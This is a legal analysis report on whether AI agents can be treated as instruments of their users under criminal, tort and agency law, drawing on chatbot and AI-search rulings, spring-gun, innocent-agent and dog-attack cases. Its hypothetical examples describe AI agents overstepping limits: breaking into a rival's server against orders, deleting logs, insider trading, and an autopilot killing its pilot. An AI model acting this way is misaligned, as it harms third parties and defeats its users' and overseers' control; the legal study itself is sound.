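# Instrumentality doctrine and AI agents: where treating an agent as a tool stops tracking intent and causation

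## What it means to treat something as an instrument

In law, treating a thing as an instrument means counting what it does as the act of the person who uses it. If someone swings a hammer at a window and it breaks, the law says that person broke the window. Courts and legislators have treated trained dogs, cars, vending machines and trading programs the same way, and more recently chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) software. Criminal lawyers apply a version of this idea even to people, when one person tricks another into carrying out a crime. No court has stated one general "instrumentality doctrine". This report uses the name for the whole family of these rules, which come from criminal law, tort (the law of civil wrongs), contract and agency law.

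Treating a hammer as an instrument is easy to justify. The hammer has no knowledge or purposes, it behaves the same way every time, and the user directs each blow and can stop at any moment. So when someone breaks a window with a hammer, the broken window is usually good evidence of what they meant to do, and there is no doubt who caused it. An AI system that picks its own route to a goal may lack some of these features. The question is at what point its conduct stops being good evidence of what its user intended or caused.

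"Instrumentality" has other legal uses that this report does not cover. In forfeiture law, it means property used to commit a crime, such as a smuggler's boat, which the state may seize. In company law, judges call a subsidiary the "mere instrumentality" or alter ego of its parent when they are willing to ignore its separate legal existence. Under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court may infer negligence from the accident alone, traditionally only if the defendant had exclusive control of the instrumentality that caused the damage. Courts were already relaxing that condition when *Fraud, Negligence, and Strict Tort*, an American law-review comment, surveyed the cases.

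### The Restatement comment

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, states the rule for software most plainly. The Institute is a private body of judges, practising lawyers and law professors, and its Restatements set out what its members take the judge-made law of the US states to be. Restatements are not binding by themselves, but judges often cite them, and a rule becomes law in a state once that state's courts adopt it.

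Agency law concerns relationships in which one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control, with the consent of both. Section 1.04 of the Restatement defines "person", and comment e explains that only a person can fill either role because both require the ability to hold legal rights and owe legal duties. Inanimate objects and animals lack that ability, and the comment groups computer programs with them, calling programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Powell points out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (2020) that the comment qualifies this statement with the words "[a]t present".

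In one of the comment's illustrations, which Seng and Tan (2021) use in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from the local shop and pays the shop afterwards. If the dog fetches beer one day without an order, the owner still owes for it. The dog is not an agent. In Seng and Tan's account, the owner has bought the beer *through* the dog, which is different from having someone else buy it on the owner's behalf. They call this the instrumentality principle and also find it in the statutes on electronic contracts.

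Comment e also covers malfunction. If a program goes wrong in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the legal consequences for the user are the same as when any other instrument goes wrong. This does not make users answerable for everything their software does. A driver whose brakes fail without warning has still driven into the wall, but no court would find that the driver meant to. The driver's liability depends on the ordinary rules about faulty cars, and the user of faulty software is in the same position. A judge can use the comment to decide whose instrument the program was, but not what that person intended.

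How long "at present" lasts is disputed. Powell argues that the Institute had only simple programs in mind, because it relied on a 2000 article by Joseph Sommer that described a programmed machine as merely responding to its internal programming. Powell calls such programs automated and contrasts them with autonomous systems, which can operate in surroundings nobody defined beforehand and react to events nobody foresaw. Powell argues that the law should recognise autonomous systems as persons.

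Seng and Tan think the distinction is overblown, because a surprising output is not a sign of independence. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that played the board game Go against the professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to the commentators, but it turned the game. They argue that AlphaGo was still pursuing a measure of success people had given it, within limits people had set. That is surely right about AlphaGo, which could only place stones on a board. But people fixed only the aim and the limits, and nobody chose move 37. This gap is harmless in Go, because every move open to the program was within the rules, but it matters when some of the actions available to an agent are crimes.

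### Act, fault, cause and attribution

Separating the basic legal concepts helps show what treating something as an instrument does and does not settle. Suppose a householder burns rubbish in the garden and the neighbour's fence catches fire.

The *act* is the conduct itself, here lighting the fire. Criminal statutes tend to describe the act narrowly, and a defendant who has not done it has not committed that offence.

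The *mental element*, in Latin *mens rea*, is the state of mind that the offence or civil wrong requires. The US Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute completed in 1962 as a pattern for state criminal codes, sorts it into four grades:

- **Purpose.** The householder lit the fire in order to burn the fence.
- **Knowledge.** The householder only wanted to be rid of the rubbish, but was practically certain that the fence would go too.
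- **Recklessness.** The householder noticed a serious risk to the fence, had no good reason to run it, and lit the fire anyway.
- **Negligence.** The risk never crossed the householder's mind, though it would have occurred to a reasonable person.

The Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care for criminal negligence, while an ordinary lapse is usually enough in a civil claim. Some rules impose strict liability, which requires no mental element.

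*Causation* has two parts, factual and legal. The householder's fire is a factual cause if the fence would not have burnt without it. It is also a legal cause if the link is close enough to justify liability, which generally depends on whether the harm was of a foreseeable kind and whether another act or event intervened. If the fire has almost died and a passer-by pours petrol on the embers, the householder's fire is still a factual cause of the burnt fence, but the passer-by's act may well prevent it from being a legal cause.

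*Attribution* means counting one actor's conduct or knowledge as another's. If a gardener starts a fire in the course of the job and it burns a fence, a court can make the employer pay for the fence, even though the employer never went near it. Attribution requires two actors, so it doesn't apply when a householder starts the fire with a match, because the householder is the only actor. When a judge calls something an instrument, the judge treats its movements as part of the user's own act, and every question about fault and cause concerns the user. Many judges use the terms loosely and speak of attributing a machine's output to its owner when they mean that the machine is the owner's instrument.

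### Three rulings on recent software

Commentators most often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

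Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers's paraphrase, although *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes it as the airline's own argument. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

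The case is a weaker precedent for AI than its fame suggests. Air Canada never disclosed what sort of chatbot it used, and Desai and Riedl (2026) note in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that many chatbots only match keywords to templates. The claim was also for negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers had to find, and did find, that the airline failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy. The case never addressed whether anyone at Air Canada meant to mislead Moffatt.

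In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich considered Google's "AI Overviews", summaries that a generative AI model writes in response to search queries. When users searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, the overview linked the publisher and one of its companies to subscription traps and other shady practices. According to the publishers, it had mixed in information about unrelated firms. Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information automatically and so, like an ordinary search engine, should be liable only after notice of an obvious violation. The court held that the answers were attributable to Google and prohibited most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

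Vetrugno (2026) summarises the court's reasoning in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*: an overview composes a new text, with assertions that appear in none of the pages it cites, rather than listing sources, and Google both introduced the system and controls its algorithms. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* also reports a more practical ground, that victims of machine-made falsehoods would have had no remedy if the court had treated overviews like search results. Google told The Decoder, for *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), that the overviews are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web. It also said that it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, so the ruling was not yet final. Under German law an injunction of this kind requires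 no fault, so the publishers had to show that the statement was unlawful and that it was Google's, but not what anyone at Google knew or wanted.

The third ruling concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which does have a mental element. It applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an optional Assistant that shops on the user's instructions. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives directions for its next step. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of the Amazon store, and sued when the Assistant continued to access it.

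On 4 August 2026, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won in the lower court. Perplexity argued that its Assistant was mere software, with no intent apart from what the user directed. Amazon argued that the Assistant acted autonomously and took its directions from Perplexity's servers, which made its conduct Perplexity's. The judges wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the shopper is the one who uses it to access Amazon. They decided on access alone and did not reach the other elements of the claim. They also left open what would follow if Perplexity exercised more control over the Assistant, and whether Perplexity might be liable in tort.

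None of the judges in the three cases treated the software as an actor in its own right, but they differed on whose instrument it was. In British Columbia and Munich it was the *deployer*'s, the company that used the software in its product. In the Amazon case it was the *user*'s, the person who gave it the task. There may also be a separate *developer*, who trained or built the underlying model, and the Restatement's phrase "the persons who use them" does not help a judge choose among these. Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026), objects that the Ninth Circuit's choice depended on where the software happened to run. The Assistant works through a browser on the shopper's own computer, but agents increasingly run on the provider's machines.

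The rulings also give almost no support for inferring what a person intended from what the software did, though they are decent authority that a company cannot disclaim responsibility for its software. The Munich court did not require fault, the Canadian tribunal required only carelessness, and the American judges, although they were considering a statute about intentional conduct, did not reach the question of intent.

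### AI agents and the price-list example

An *AI agent* is software, usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal somebody has given it. This use of "agent" comes from computer science, where the word covers anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, including a thermostat. Unlike agency in law, it doesn't require consent. So it is consistent to say that an AI agent is not an agent in law, though some writers would still apply parts of agency law to it.

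Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and AI agents to autopilots. A person can give an agent a long, open-ended goal, and the agent will draw up a plan and carry it out with search engines, spreadsheets and other tools, under limited supervision. In an example Kolt borrows from Mustafa Suleyman, a person tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000, and the agent chooses the platform, product and method.

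Desai and Riedl distinguish agents that run on language models from older software agents. A trading system or a robot vacuum cleaner has a finite set of responses, which an engineer could in principle list, even if there are too many to test. An agent that runs on a language model can respond with anything a person could put into words, and there is no obvious limit to the actions it can generate. This weakens Seng and Tan's point about human-drawn limits, at least for agents with broad access to tools. An agent's *discretion* is the range of means it may choose among without a person choosing for it.

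The rest of the argument uses four versions of one example. A firm wants a rival's price list by Friday. The list is behind a login on the rival's server, and the rival has not agreed to give the firm access. The user is the employee assigned to get the list.

| Version | What the user provides | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A script with fixed steps, and a password that the user stole | Logs in with the stolen password and copies the list |
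| 2 | An AI agent, the goal, and permission to use the same stolen password | Logs in with the stolen password and copies the list |
| 3 | An AI agent and the goal, with nothing about means | Finds a leaked password, logs in with it and copies the list |
| 4 | An AI agent, the goal, and an order not to enter the rival's systems | Enters them anyway and copies the list |

The script in Version 1 is a *deterministic program*, which always gives the same output for the same input, within limits its programmer set. The user has chosen every step. In Version 2 the user has approved the break-in without requiring it, and the agent might have found the prices in a public catalogue instead. The user in Version 3 may never have thought about passwords, whereas the user in Version 4 considered entry and ruled it out. The example does not specify what either user knew about how such agents tend to behave.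 In all four versions the firm has its list by Friday, and the rival's server logs might look much the same.

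## Tools, traps and unwitting people: acting through something that shares no guilt

In the simplest case, a person who already has the mental element for an offence sets something in motion, harm follows, and nobody else involved is guilty. The law then treats the harm as that person's own act. This covers a hammer blow and a shot from a gun rigged to fire when a burglar opens a door, even if the owner is miles away. Less obviously, it also covers a five-year-old child giving the victim poison that the person supplied.

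### Spring guns

A spring gun is a firearm rigged to go off when a door opens or a wire moves. The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse several miles from their home, and intruders had been breaking into it for about ten years. In June 1967 the Brineys tied a loaded shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and destroyed part of his shinbone. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the court upheld the verdict.

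The Brineys' main defence was that the law let them protect a building this way. The court answered that, under the first Restatement of Torts, a landowner cannot do through a mechanical device what he could not lawfully do in person. It also quoted a 1922 US Supreme Court opinion, under which the injury from a spring gun is "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it". It made no difference that the gun fired five weeks after the Brineys set it, or that they did not know who would open the door.

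Whether the Brineys meant to hurt anyone was disputed. Edward Briney said he did not, but he did not explain why he used a loaded shell or aimed the gun to hit a person already inside. Justice Larson, the only dissenter, complained that the trial judge had never clearly put the question of intent to the jury. To win damages, Katko had to prove that the Brineys set the trap, that it used excessive force and that it injured him, but not that they intended the injury. Larson seems right about the instructions, but the set-up was strong evidence of intent. The Brineys had chosen the load, the aim and the trigger, and a wired shotgun can only fire as it was set, so anyone who saw the room in June could have predicted the shooting in July.

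The device's inability to judge became an issue in *People v. Ceballos* (1974), decided by the Supreme Court of California. Don Ceballos found pry marks on his garage door, so he mounted a loaded pistol inside and wired it to the door. Two days later, while Ceballos was out, a 16-year-old with no gun or knife forced the lock and was shot in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon. On appeal he argued that he could lawfully have shot a burglar if he had been at home, so he was entitled to use the pistol to do the same in his absence. Courts in other states had accepted this argument.

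The California judges refused to apply the exception in criminal cases. They reasoned that a person on the spot may realise there is no need to shoot, but "deadly mechanical devices are without mercy or discretion" and endanger children, firemen and police officers as well as burglars. In one case the Iowa court had listed, a policeman died when he opened the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop. The judges also objected that under the exception "liability depends upon fortuitous results". Two owners could set identical traps in the same frame of mind, yet only one might be guilty of a crime, depending on who came to the door.

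The opinion also cites a rule from the second Restatement of Torts that treats the owner of a trap more strictly than someone who shoots in person. A householder who is present can rely on a reasonable but mistaken belief that an intruder is dangerous. Because a trap forms no beliefs that could be excused as mistaken, its owner escapes liability only if the intruder really was dangerous.

The pistol's lack of discretion was therefore a reason to forbid its use, but not the reason the shooting counted as Ceballos's act. If the pistol could have told a teenager from an armed robber, Ceballos could have argued more strongly that the force was justified, but he would still have meant it to shoot any burglar it shot. Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, connects *Katko* with security robots, and a robot with cameras might partly meet the California court's concern. It would also weaken the evidence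 against its owner, because someone who tells a robot to keep people out has not decided whom it will hurt, or whether it will hurt anyone.

Legislatures have dealt with traps more directly. Under the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017), anyone who sets a trap meant for a person to spring and capable of causing serious injury commits an offence. The crime is complete once the trap is set, so liability doesn't depend on whether anyone is hurt.

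### Innocent agents

Courts apply much the same reasoning when the thing set in motion is a person. In *R v Michael* (1840), Catherine Michael wanted to kill her nine-month-old son. She gave his nurse, Sarah Stephens, a bottle of laudanum, a poisonous preparation of opium, and told her to give him a teaspoonful every night as medicine. Stephens thought the baby didn't need medicine and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. Several days later, while she was out, her own five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a large dose, which killed him. These facts come from Lexplug's summary of the case, which is mistakenly titled *People v. Acosta*.

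The jury found Michael guilty of murder, and the trial judge asked a panel of senior judges whether she had "administered" the poison. They held that she had. According to Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, the child was an involuntary agent, and it was as though Michael had given the dose herself.

The idea goes back at least to *Rex v Saunders and Archer* (1573). A man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she, not knowing it was poisoned, passed it to their daughter, who ate it and died. The court held that he had murdered the daughter and that his wife was innocent. Lawyers call people like the wife and the five-year-old *innocent agents* because they carry out another person's crime without the guilty mind, or the capacity for guilt, that would make it theirs.

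At common law, a court could convict someone of helping or encouraging a crime only if somebody else was guilty of committing it. Without the doctrine of innocent agency, a planner who used an unwitting helper would have escaped conviction. Williams (1992) explains in *Innocent Agency and Causation* that the doctrine makes the planner the perpetrator, rather than an accessory to something that was no crime. According to *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law*, the court disregards the innocent agent's participation.

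American legislation contains two versions of this rule. Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code applies to a defendant who has "the kind of culpability that is sufficient for the commission of the offense" and "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct". Under federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2(b)), anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offence "if directly performed by him or another" is punishable as a principal, meaning as the one who committed the crime.

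The Model Penal Code's version requires an innocent *person*, and software isn't one. This should rarely matter, because a prosecutor who can prove that a defendant used software to commit a crime can treat that use as the defendant's own conduct, as with a gun, and needs no rule about other people. The federal wording fits software better, since it mentions an act but not who or what performs it.

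Some offences are hard to commit through an innocent agent. Suppose a bachelor falsely tells a married friend that the friend's wife has died, and the friend remarries. The friend is innocent, and convicting the bachelor of bigamy is odd because he has never been married. The words "or another" in the federal provision avoid this problem, because it is enough that somebody would have committed an offence by doing the act directly. Most computer crimes apply to "whoever" does the act, so the problem should rarely arise with AI agents.

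### Why the intermediary's choices do not matter

Stephens decided not to give the medicine, and her son decided to give it. If an instrument had to lack a will of its own, neither of them would qualify.

Neither of them chose to poison a baby, though. If Stephens had followed her instructions, she would have been choosing to give a sick child medicine. Her five-year-old son chose to give the baby something from a bottle, and he was below the age of criminal responsibility anyway. In law, a person's choice can break the causal link to whoever acted earlier only if that person understands what makes the act criminal and is free to refuse. The House of Lords found such a break in a case discussed by Cherkassky, in which a drug user injected himself with a syringe that his supplier had prepared.

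*Michael* stretches the idea of an instrument a long way. Michael never spoke to the boy, and her plan had already failed when he picked up the bottle, so it is hard to say that she *used* him. The case may be better explained by causation, which Williams thought deserved more attention in discussions of innocent agency. The judges upheld a murder conviction although the poison reached the baby by a route that nobody had planned. On either reading, Michael was connected to the death because she had wanted this child to die of this poison and had put it within reach.

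So an intermediary can have a good deal of discretion and still be an instrument. The rule depends on two other facts: the defendant intended the offence, or had whatever lesser mental element it requires, and the intermediary was innocent. (The defendant must also have caused the act, which is a separate problem.)

### Testing the rule on AI agents

An AI agent cannot be guilty of anything, so it always fits the role of innocent agent. But its innocence doesn't show whether the user is guilty.

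In Version 2, the employee who wants the rival's price list lets the agent use a stolen password. The chance that the agent would have found the prices lawfully is no better a defence than the chance that Stephens would have thrown the laudanum away. The login is the employee's act if the employee meant the agent to log in when that proved useful, and the agent did so.

In Version 3, where the agent finds a leaked password for itself, the innocent-agent rule does not help the prosecution. The rule lets a court convict someone who acts through an innocent intermediary, but only if that person has the fault the offence requires. Michael did, because she intended to kill before she handed over the bottle. There is no crime to attribute to the employee unless they foresaw enough for one of the lower grades of fault and the offence accepts that grade. The employee's case is stronger in Version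 4, where they forbade entry.

If a freelance researcher had used the leaked password in Version 3, the researcher would be guilty of hacking, and nobody would need to stretch the law to hold the employee liable. If an agent used it instead, no possible defendant would have a guilty mind. *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent then trades on inside information or sets up a pyramid scheme. The post describes this as a crime for which no one is responsible. Strictly, if the offence requires intent and nobody had it, no crime has taken place, even though there are victims.

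The same post points out that AI agents can hire people through online labour platforms. A worker who collects a parcel or opens an account on an agent's instructions may not know why, and would then be an innocent agent too. The user, the software and the worker could all contribute to a fraud without any of them being guilty of it.

A user might try to exploit this by giving a vague instruction and hoping that the agent will break in. That user is as guilty as Michael, who also hid her purpose from the person she was using, but the user's guilt is harder to prove. Michael's lie to the nurse about medicine was evidence against her. An instruction such as "get me the price list by Friday" doesn't reveal a hidden purpose, because an honest colleague could write the same words.

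An agent may also do what the user intended and then go further. Suppose that in Version 2 the agent deletes the server's logs after copying the list. The employee meant it to enter the server but not to destroy anything, so the rule makes the employee guilty of the entry but not, without some further ground, of the deletion. The poisoned apple case is different because murder requires an intention to kill a person, and the husband intended to kill someone, although the wrong person died. A court has to compare the user's intention with the definition of each offence separately.

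Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a gap that has less to do with intent than with the act. In their example, a user asks a program called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy large quantities of copyrighted material. They argue that the user is not directly liable, because the law requires a deliberate act of copying and the user's general request is too remote from it. Direct infringement in US copyright law does not require an intention to infringe, so the missing element is the act. Courts may find that act more easily than Mukherjee and Chang expect. In the Amazon case, the Ninth Circuit readily described the shopper as the one who accessed the store through Perplexity's Assistant, although that shopper had specifically asked the Assistant to do so.

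### Hallevy's "perpetration via another"

The Israeli criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy applied the doctrine to AI well before language-model agents existed. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposed three models of liability. Under one of them, *perpetration via another*, the machine counts as an innocent agent, like a child or a mentally incompetent person, and the perpetrator is whoever used it to commit the offence. The perpetrator may be a programmer who writes software to make a factory robot burn the factory down at night, or an owner who orders a household robot to attack any intruder.

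The *natural probable consequence* model covers people who did not intend an offence but should have foreseen it. Hallevy's example is an autopilot, instructed to protect its mission, that treats the pilot's attempt to turn back as a threat and kills the pilot. Under *direct liability*, the machine itself is the offender. In the preface to a later book, Hallevy concedes that perhaps no technological system should bear criminal liability yet, but argues that existing definitions of crime lead to such liability unless legislators change them.

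Perpetration via another requires an intermediary without guilt, and an intermediary without a mind meets that requirement. The Human Rights Research Center argues that the model would need a new definition of agency because AI, unlike human or animal agents, has no motives of its own and merely passes on instructions from its programming and data. At most, this objection shows that Hallevy did not need to compare the robot to a child and could have compared it to a spring gun.

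Other critics say that a learning system's own processing, which its makers do not control, has too much influence on the outcome for a court to blame the programmer. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with *Michael*, in which a child's unprompted decision determined the outcome and the mother was still guilty of murder. The argument is stronger when the programmer intended nothing unlawful, but then the lack of intent already defeats the charge.

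That missing intent is the model's most serious limit, and Hallevy recognised it. He did not think perpetration via another suited a machine that commits an offence based on its own accumulated experience, when nobody designed or ordered it to. Similarly, according to a commentary in Just Security, the unpredictability of generative AI systems arguably shields the companies behind them where an offence requires knowing or wilful conduct. The model therefore works best for the robot arsonist, where ordinary rules about tools would also lead to a conviction, and helps least in cases like Version 3.

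The philosopher Sebastian Köhler suggests that people can be responsible for what certain sorts of agents do because they use those agents as instruments. This is plausible as an account of moral responsibility, and it could support a duty to pay for the damage. But it cannot replace the mental element in a criminal statute, because a person can use an instrument without intending everything that results.

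Hallevy's model also leaves open which human is the perpetrator when one person has the knowledge and another has the aim. A developer might know that an agent sometimes logs in with leaked passwords but have never heard of the price list. The employee might want the list badly without knowing that the agent does this. Michael both knew what was in the bottle and wanted the baby dead. The innocent-agent doctrine has no rule for combining one person's knowledge with another person's aim.

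## Animals: command, training and known tendencies

Unlike a spring gun, which fires only as its owner set it, an animal moves by itself and may attack without an order or ignore one. When an owner sets a dog on somebody, courts treat the dog as a weapon and the attack as the owner's own act. When nobody gave an order, they usually look at what the owner knew about the dog and how carefully the owner kept it.

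### Dogs on command

In November 1972, Michael Tarrant walked into David Weinberg's bedroom in Roxbury, Massachusetts, with a kitchen knife and a medium-sized German shepherd named King. He ordered Weinberg not to move and took a radio and about sixty dollars. King wandered around the room, came within a couple of feet of the mattress, and went back to Tarrant when called. A jury convicted Tarrant of armed robbery, which requires a dangerous weapon.

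The Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Tarrant* (1974), reasoning that people can teach dogs to attack on command and so use them as "instruments of harm". Tarrant appealed again, arguing that a dog is a neutral object, so the prosecution had to show that King had growled or that Tarrant had threatened to set him on Weinberg. The state's highest court, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, disagreed in *Commonwealth v. Tarrant* (1975). Under its test, a neutral object counts as a dangerous weapon if it appears able to inflict harm, the victim reasonably sees it that way, and the robber means to use it to frighten the victim. The judges compared King to an unloaded gun, which had been enough for armed robbery in an earlier case. The jury had to find intent only on Tarrant's part, even if King was perfectly gentle.

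In *People v. Nealis* (1991), a California case, the defendant drove into a restaurant car park with a doberman running beside her car. She urged it to attack Roberto Robles, who worked at the restaurant and was waiting outside, and for nearly ten minutes it growled and tried to bite him. She left and returned a few minutes later, as Robles's girlfriend, Diana Gutierrez, was walking towards the restaurant. The defendant shouted "Get her! Get her!" and the dog bit Gutierrez's leg. A jury convicted the defendant of assault with a deadly weapon.

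In California, an object counts as a deadly weapon if someone uses it in a way that can, and is likely to, cause death or great bodily injury. No court in the state had applied this test to a dog, so Presiding Judge Roberson surveyed decisions from elsewhere. In several, the defendant had shouted something like "get 'em" or "sic 'er" and the dog had obeyed. Roberson read these cases as involving dogs trained to respond to the defendant, and extended them slightly to cover a dog "without training that follows such a command", provided that it is big and strong enough to seriously harm that particular victim.

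The rule about untrained dogs makes sense. The owner's order and the dog's obedience tie the attack to the owner, and it hardly matters how the dog became obedient. This is also the part of the case that carries over most easily to AI agents. If a user tells an agent to break in and it does, the break-in is tied to the user even if nobody built the agent for burglary.

Prosecutors don't always have to prove what words a defendant used to command an animal. In *Commonwealth v. Fettes* (Massachusetts Appeals Court, 2005), a landlady accused Christopher Fettes of letting his dog foul the roof and yard of her building. The dog, an eight-month-old pit bull terrier, was standing calmly beside him on a tightly wound leash. As she walked away, she heard Fettes say a "short phrase" to it in a stern voice and saw him let out some of the leash. The dog immediately lunged and bit her hand, causing nerve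 damage.

Fettes argued that the prosecution had not proved what he said or that anyone had trained the dog to attack, and had not ruled out that it acted "of its own volition". The court upheld his conviction for assault and battery with a dangerous weapon. The jury could infer from the order of events that Fettes had either deliberately provoked the attack or recklessly loosened his grip. Recklessness ties an attack to the handler's intent less closely than a command does, because someone who lets out a leash during a quarrel may not want the dog to bite anyone.

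### An owner who was not there

Unlike Fettes, who was holding the leash, Jene Bodoh was in Chicago on 10 June 1995 when his two Rottweilers escaped from their enclosure in Wisconsin and pulled 14-year-old Gregory Burns off his bicycle. Burns needed more than 300 stitches. A jury convicted Bodoh of injuring someone by negligently handling a dangerous weapon, and the trial judge put him on probation for five years.

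In *State v. Bodoh* (1998), two of the three judges on the Wisconsin Court of Appeals panel upheld a dog owner's conviction. They held that an owner can "handle" a dog while in another city, since handling includes being responsible for it. But the dogs also had to be weapons, which under Wisconsin's definition depends on how a person uses or intends to use them. The prosecution seemed to suggest that an owner who knows a dog has bitten people must treat it as a weapon. The majority rejected this "absolutely". They wrote that if the legislature had wanted to punish owners merely for knowing that a dog was vicious, it could have passed such a law, as it had for animals that kill people.

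The majority therefore needed evidence that Bodoh intended his dogs to be weapons. Before the attack, he had written to the police that officers with a search warrant would not need to shoot "any watch-dogs", because the dogs would be in their kennel. June Ashford, a dog trainer, testified that a Rottweiler will attack a person only if someone has trained or conditioned it to, and that an owner who condones chasing encourages more of it. The dogs had also chased another child and bitten a neighbour's dog. But Bodoh called the dogs his "babies", his vet thought they were good-tempered, and nobody testified that he had trained them to attack.

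Presiding Judge Snyder dissented. Wisconsin already had a felony for owners whose vicious animals kill someone, but it applied only if the owner knew the animal was vicious and the victim had taken every reasonable precaution. The legislature had created no such crime for injuries, and Snyder thought it absurd for a court to create one with fewer safeguards. Snyder calculated that the ruling exposed the owners of some 187,000 licensed dogs to a felony charge whenever one got loose and bit someone. The majority replied in a footnote that only owners who intended their dogs as weapons and then handled them badly were at risk.

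In *State v. Bodoh* (1999), the Wisconsin Supreme Court affirmed the conviction, with no recorded dissent. The justices repeated that a dog is not a weapon unless its owner intends to use it as one. They conceded that the letter alone did not prove that these were attack dogs, but thought a jury could consider it together with the dogs' history. Earlier on the evening of the attack, two Rottweilers had chased another boy on a bicycle. That February the dogs had circled a teenage jogger, and one had bitten at his trouser leg. There was no evidence that Bodoh had done anything to correct them apart from work on the fence.

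Appellate judges have to accept any inference that a reasonable jury could draw, but this one is weak. People generally keep a watchdog to bark, and Ashford herself said that the breed's instinctive behaviour rarely goes beyond barking and threatening moves. The earlier incidents and the weak fence show that Bodoh knew of a risk and did too little about it, but they are poor evidence that he wanted the dogs to maul anyone. Both courts refused to let knowledge of a danger substitute for intention, then allowed the jury to infer intention largely from that knowledge. A court could reason the same way about an AI agent and treat a user's record of ignored warnings as if it showed intent.

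### What the owner knowingly kept

In a civil claim, the victim of an animal attack rarely needs to prove what the owner intended. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a companion to the Restatement of agency law, has three rules on the subject, which Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reprints:

- **Section 21** covers livestock and other animals that stray onto someone else's land. It exempts dogs and cats.
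- **Section 22** covers wild animals, meaning those from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained.
- **Section 23** covers an animal with dangerous tendencies that are abnormal for its category. The owner must have known of the tendency, or had reason to know, and the harm must result from it.

All three impose strict liability for physical harm, so a careful owner still has to pay. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2003), a standard jury instruction, holds keepers responsible "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their animals".

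Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, gives reasons for holding keepers of dangerous animals strictly liable. Few people keep wild animals, and those who do expose their neighbours to a risk they don't face in return. Dogs and cats are so common that their ordinary risks are roughly mutual. Courts also find it hard to decide whether keeping a dangerous animal at all is negligent, and strict liability gives the keeper a reason to consider whether to keep one.

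Strict liability extends only to the kind of danger that justifies it. Simons quotes the second Restatement's example of a person who keeps a tame bear. If the bear mauls a passer-by, the keeper has to pay, however careful the keeper was. If the bear escapes and falls asleep on a dark road, and a careful driver runs into it, the keeper has to pay only if negligence caused the escape.

Most dog cases depend on the owner's knowledge. A Wisconsin statute makes the owner pay for a dog's first bite, and pay double if the owner knew that the dog had already injured someone. For nearly two decades, New York allowed claims only where the owner knew or should have known that the animal was vicious. Its highest court abandoned that restriction in *Flanders v. Goodfellow*, a case about a dog that injured a postal worker (Russell and Mann, 2025, *Court Overrules Bard and Restores Negligence Liability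 for Domestic Animal Attacks*). Victims there can now rely on either a known tendency or ordinary carelessness, which the judges in *LaRocca v Lauer* call a "two-pronged approach". In England, the Animals Act 1971 also covers characteristics that an animal shows only at particular times or in particular circumstances, according to an Oxford University Press summary. A typical example is a normally placid dog that bites when guarding her puppies.

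Knowledge of a risk can also support a very serious criminal charge. The California Supreme Court considered such a charge in *People v. Knoller* (2007). Marjorie Knoller and her husband, Robert Noel, kept two huge Presa Canarios, Bane and Hera, in their San Francisco flat. A vet had warned Knoller in writing that the dogs were untrained and would be "a liability in any household". Over the following months, the dogs got out of control or threatened people and other dogs about 30 times. Noel dismissed suggestions that he muzzle them, and the couple ignored a trainer's advice. On 26 January 2001, while Noel was out, Knoller took Bane up to the roof without a muzzle. When they came back down, Bane killed a neighbour, Diane Whipple, in the corridor.

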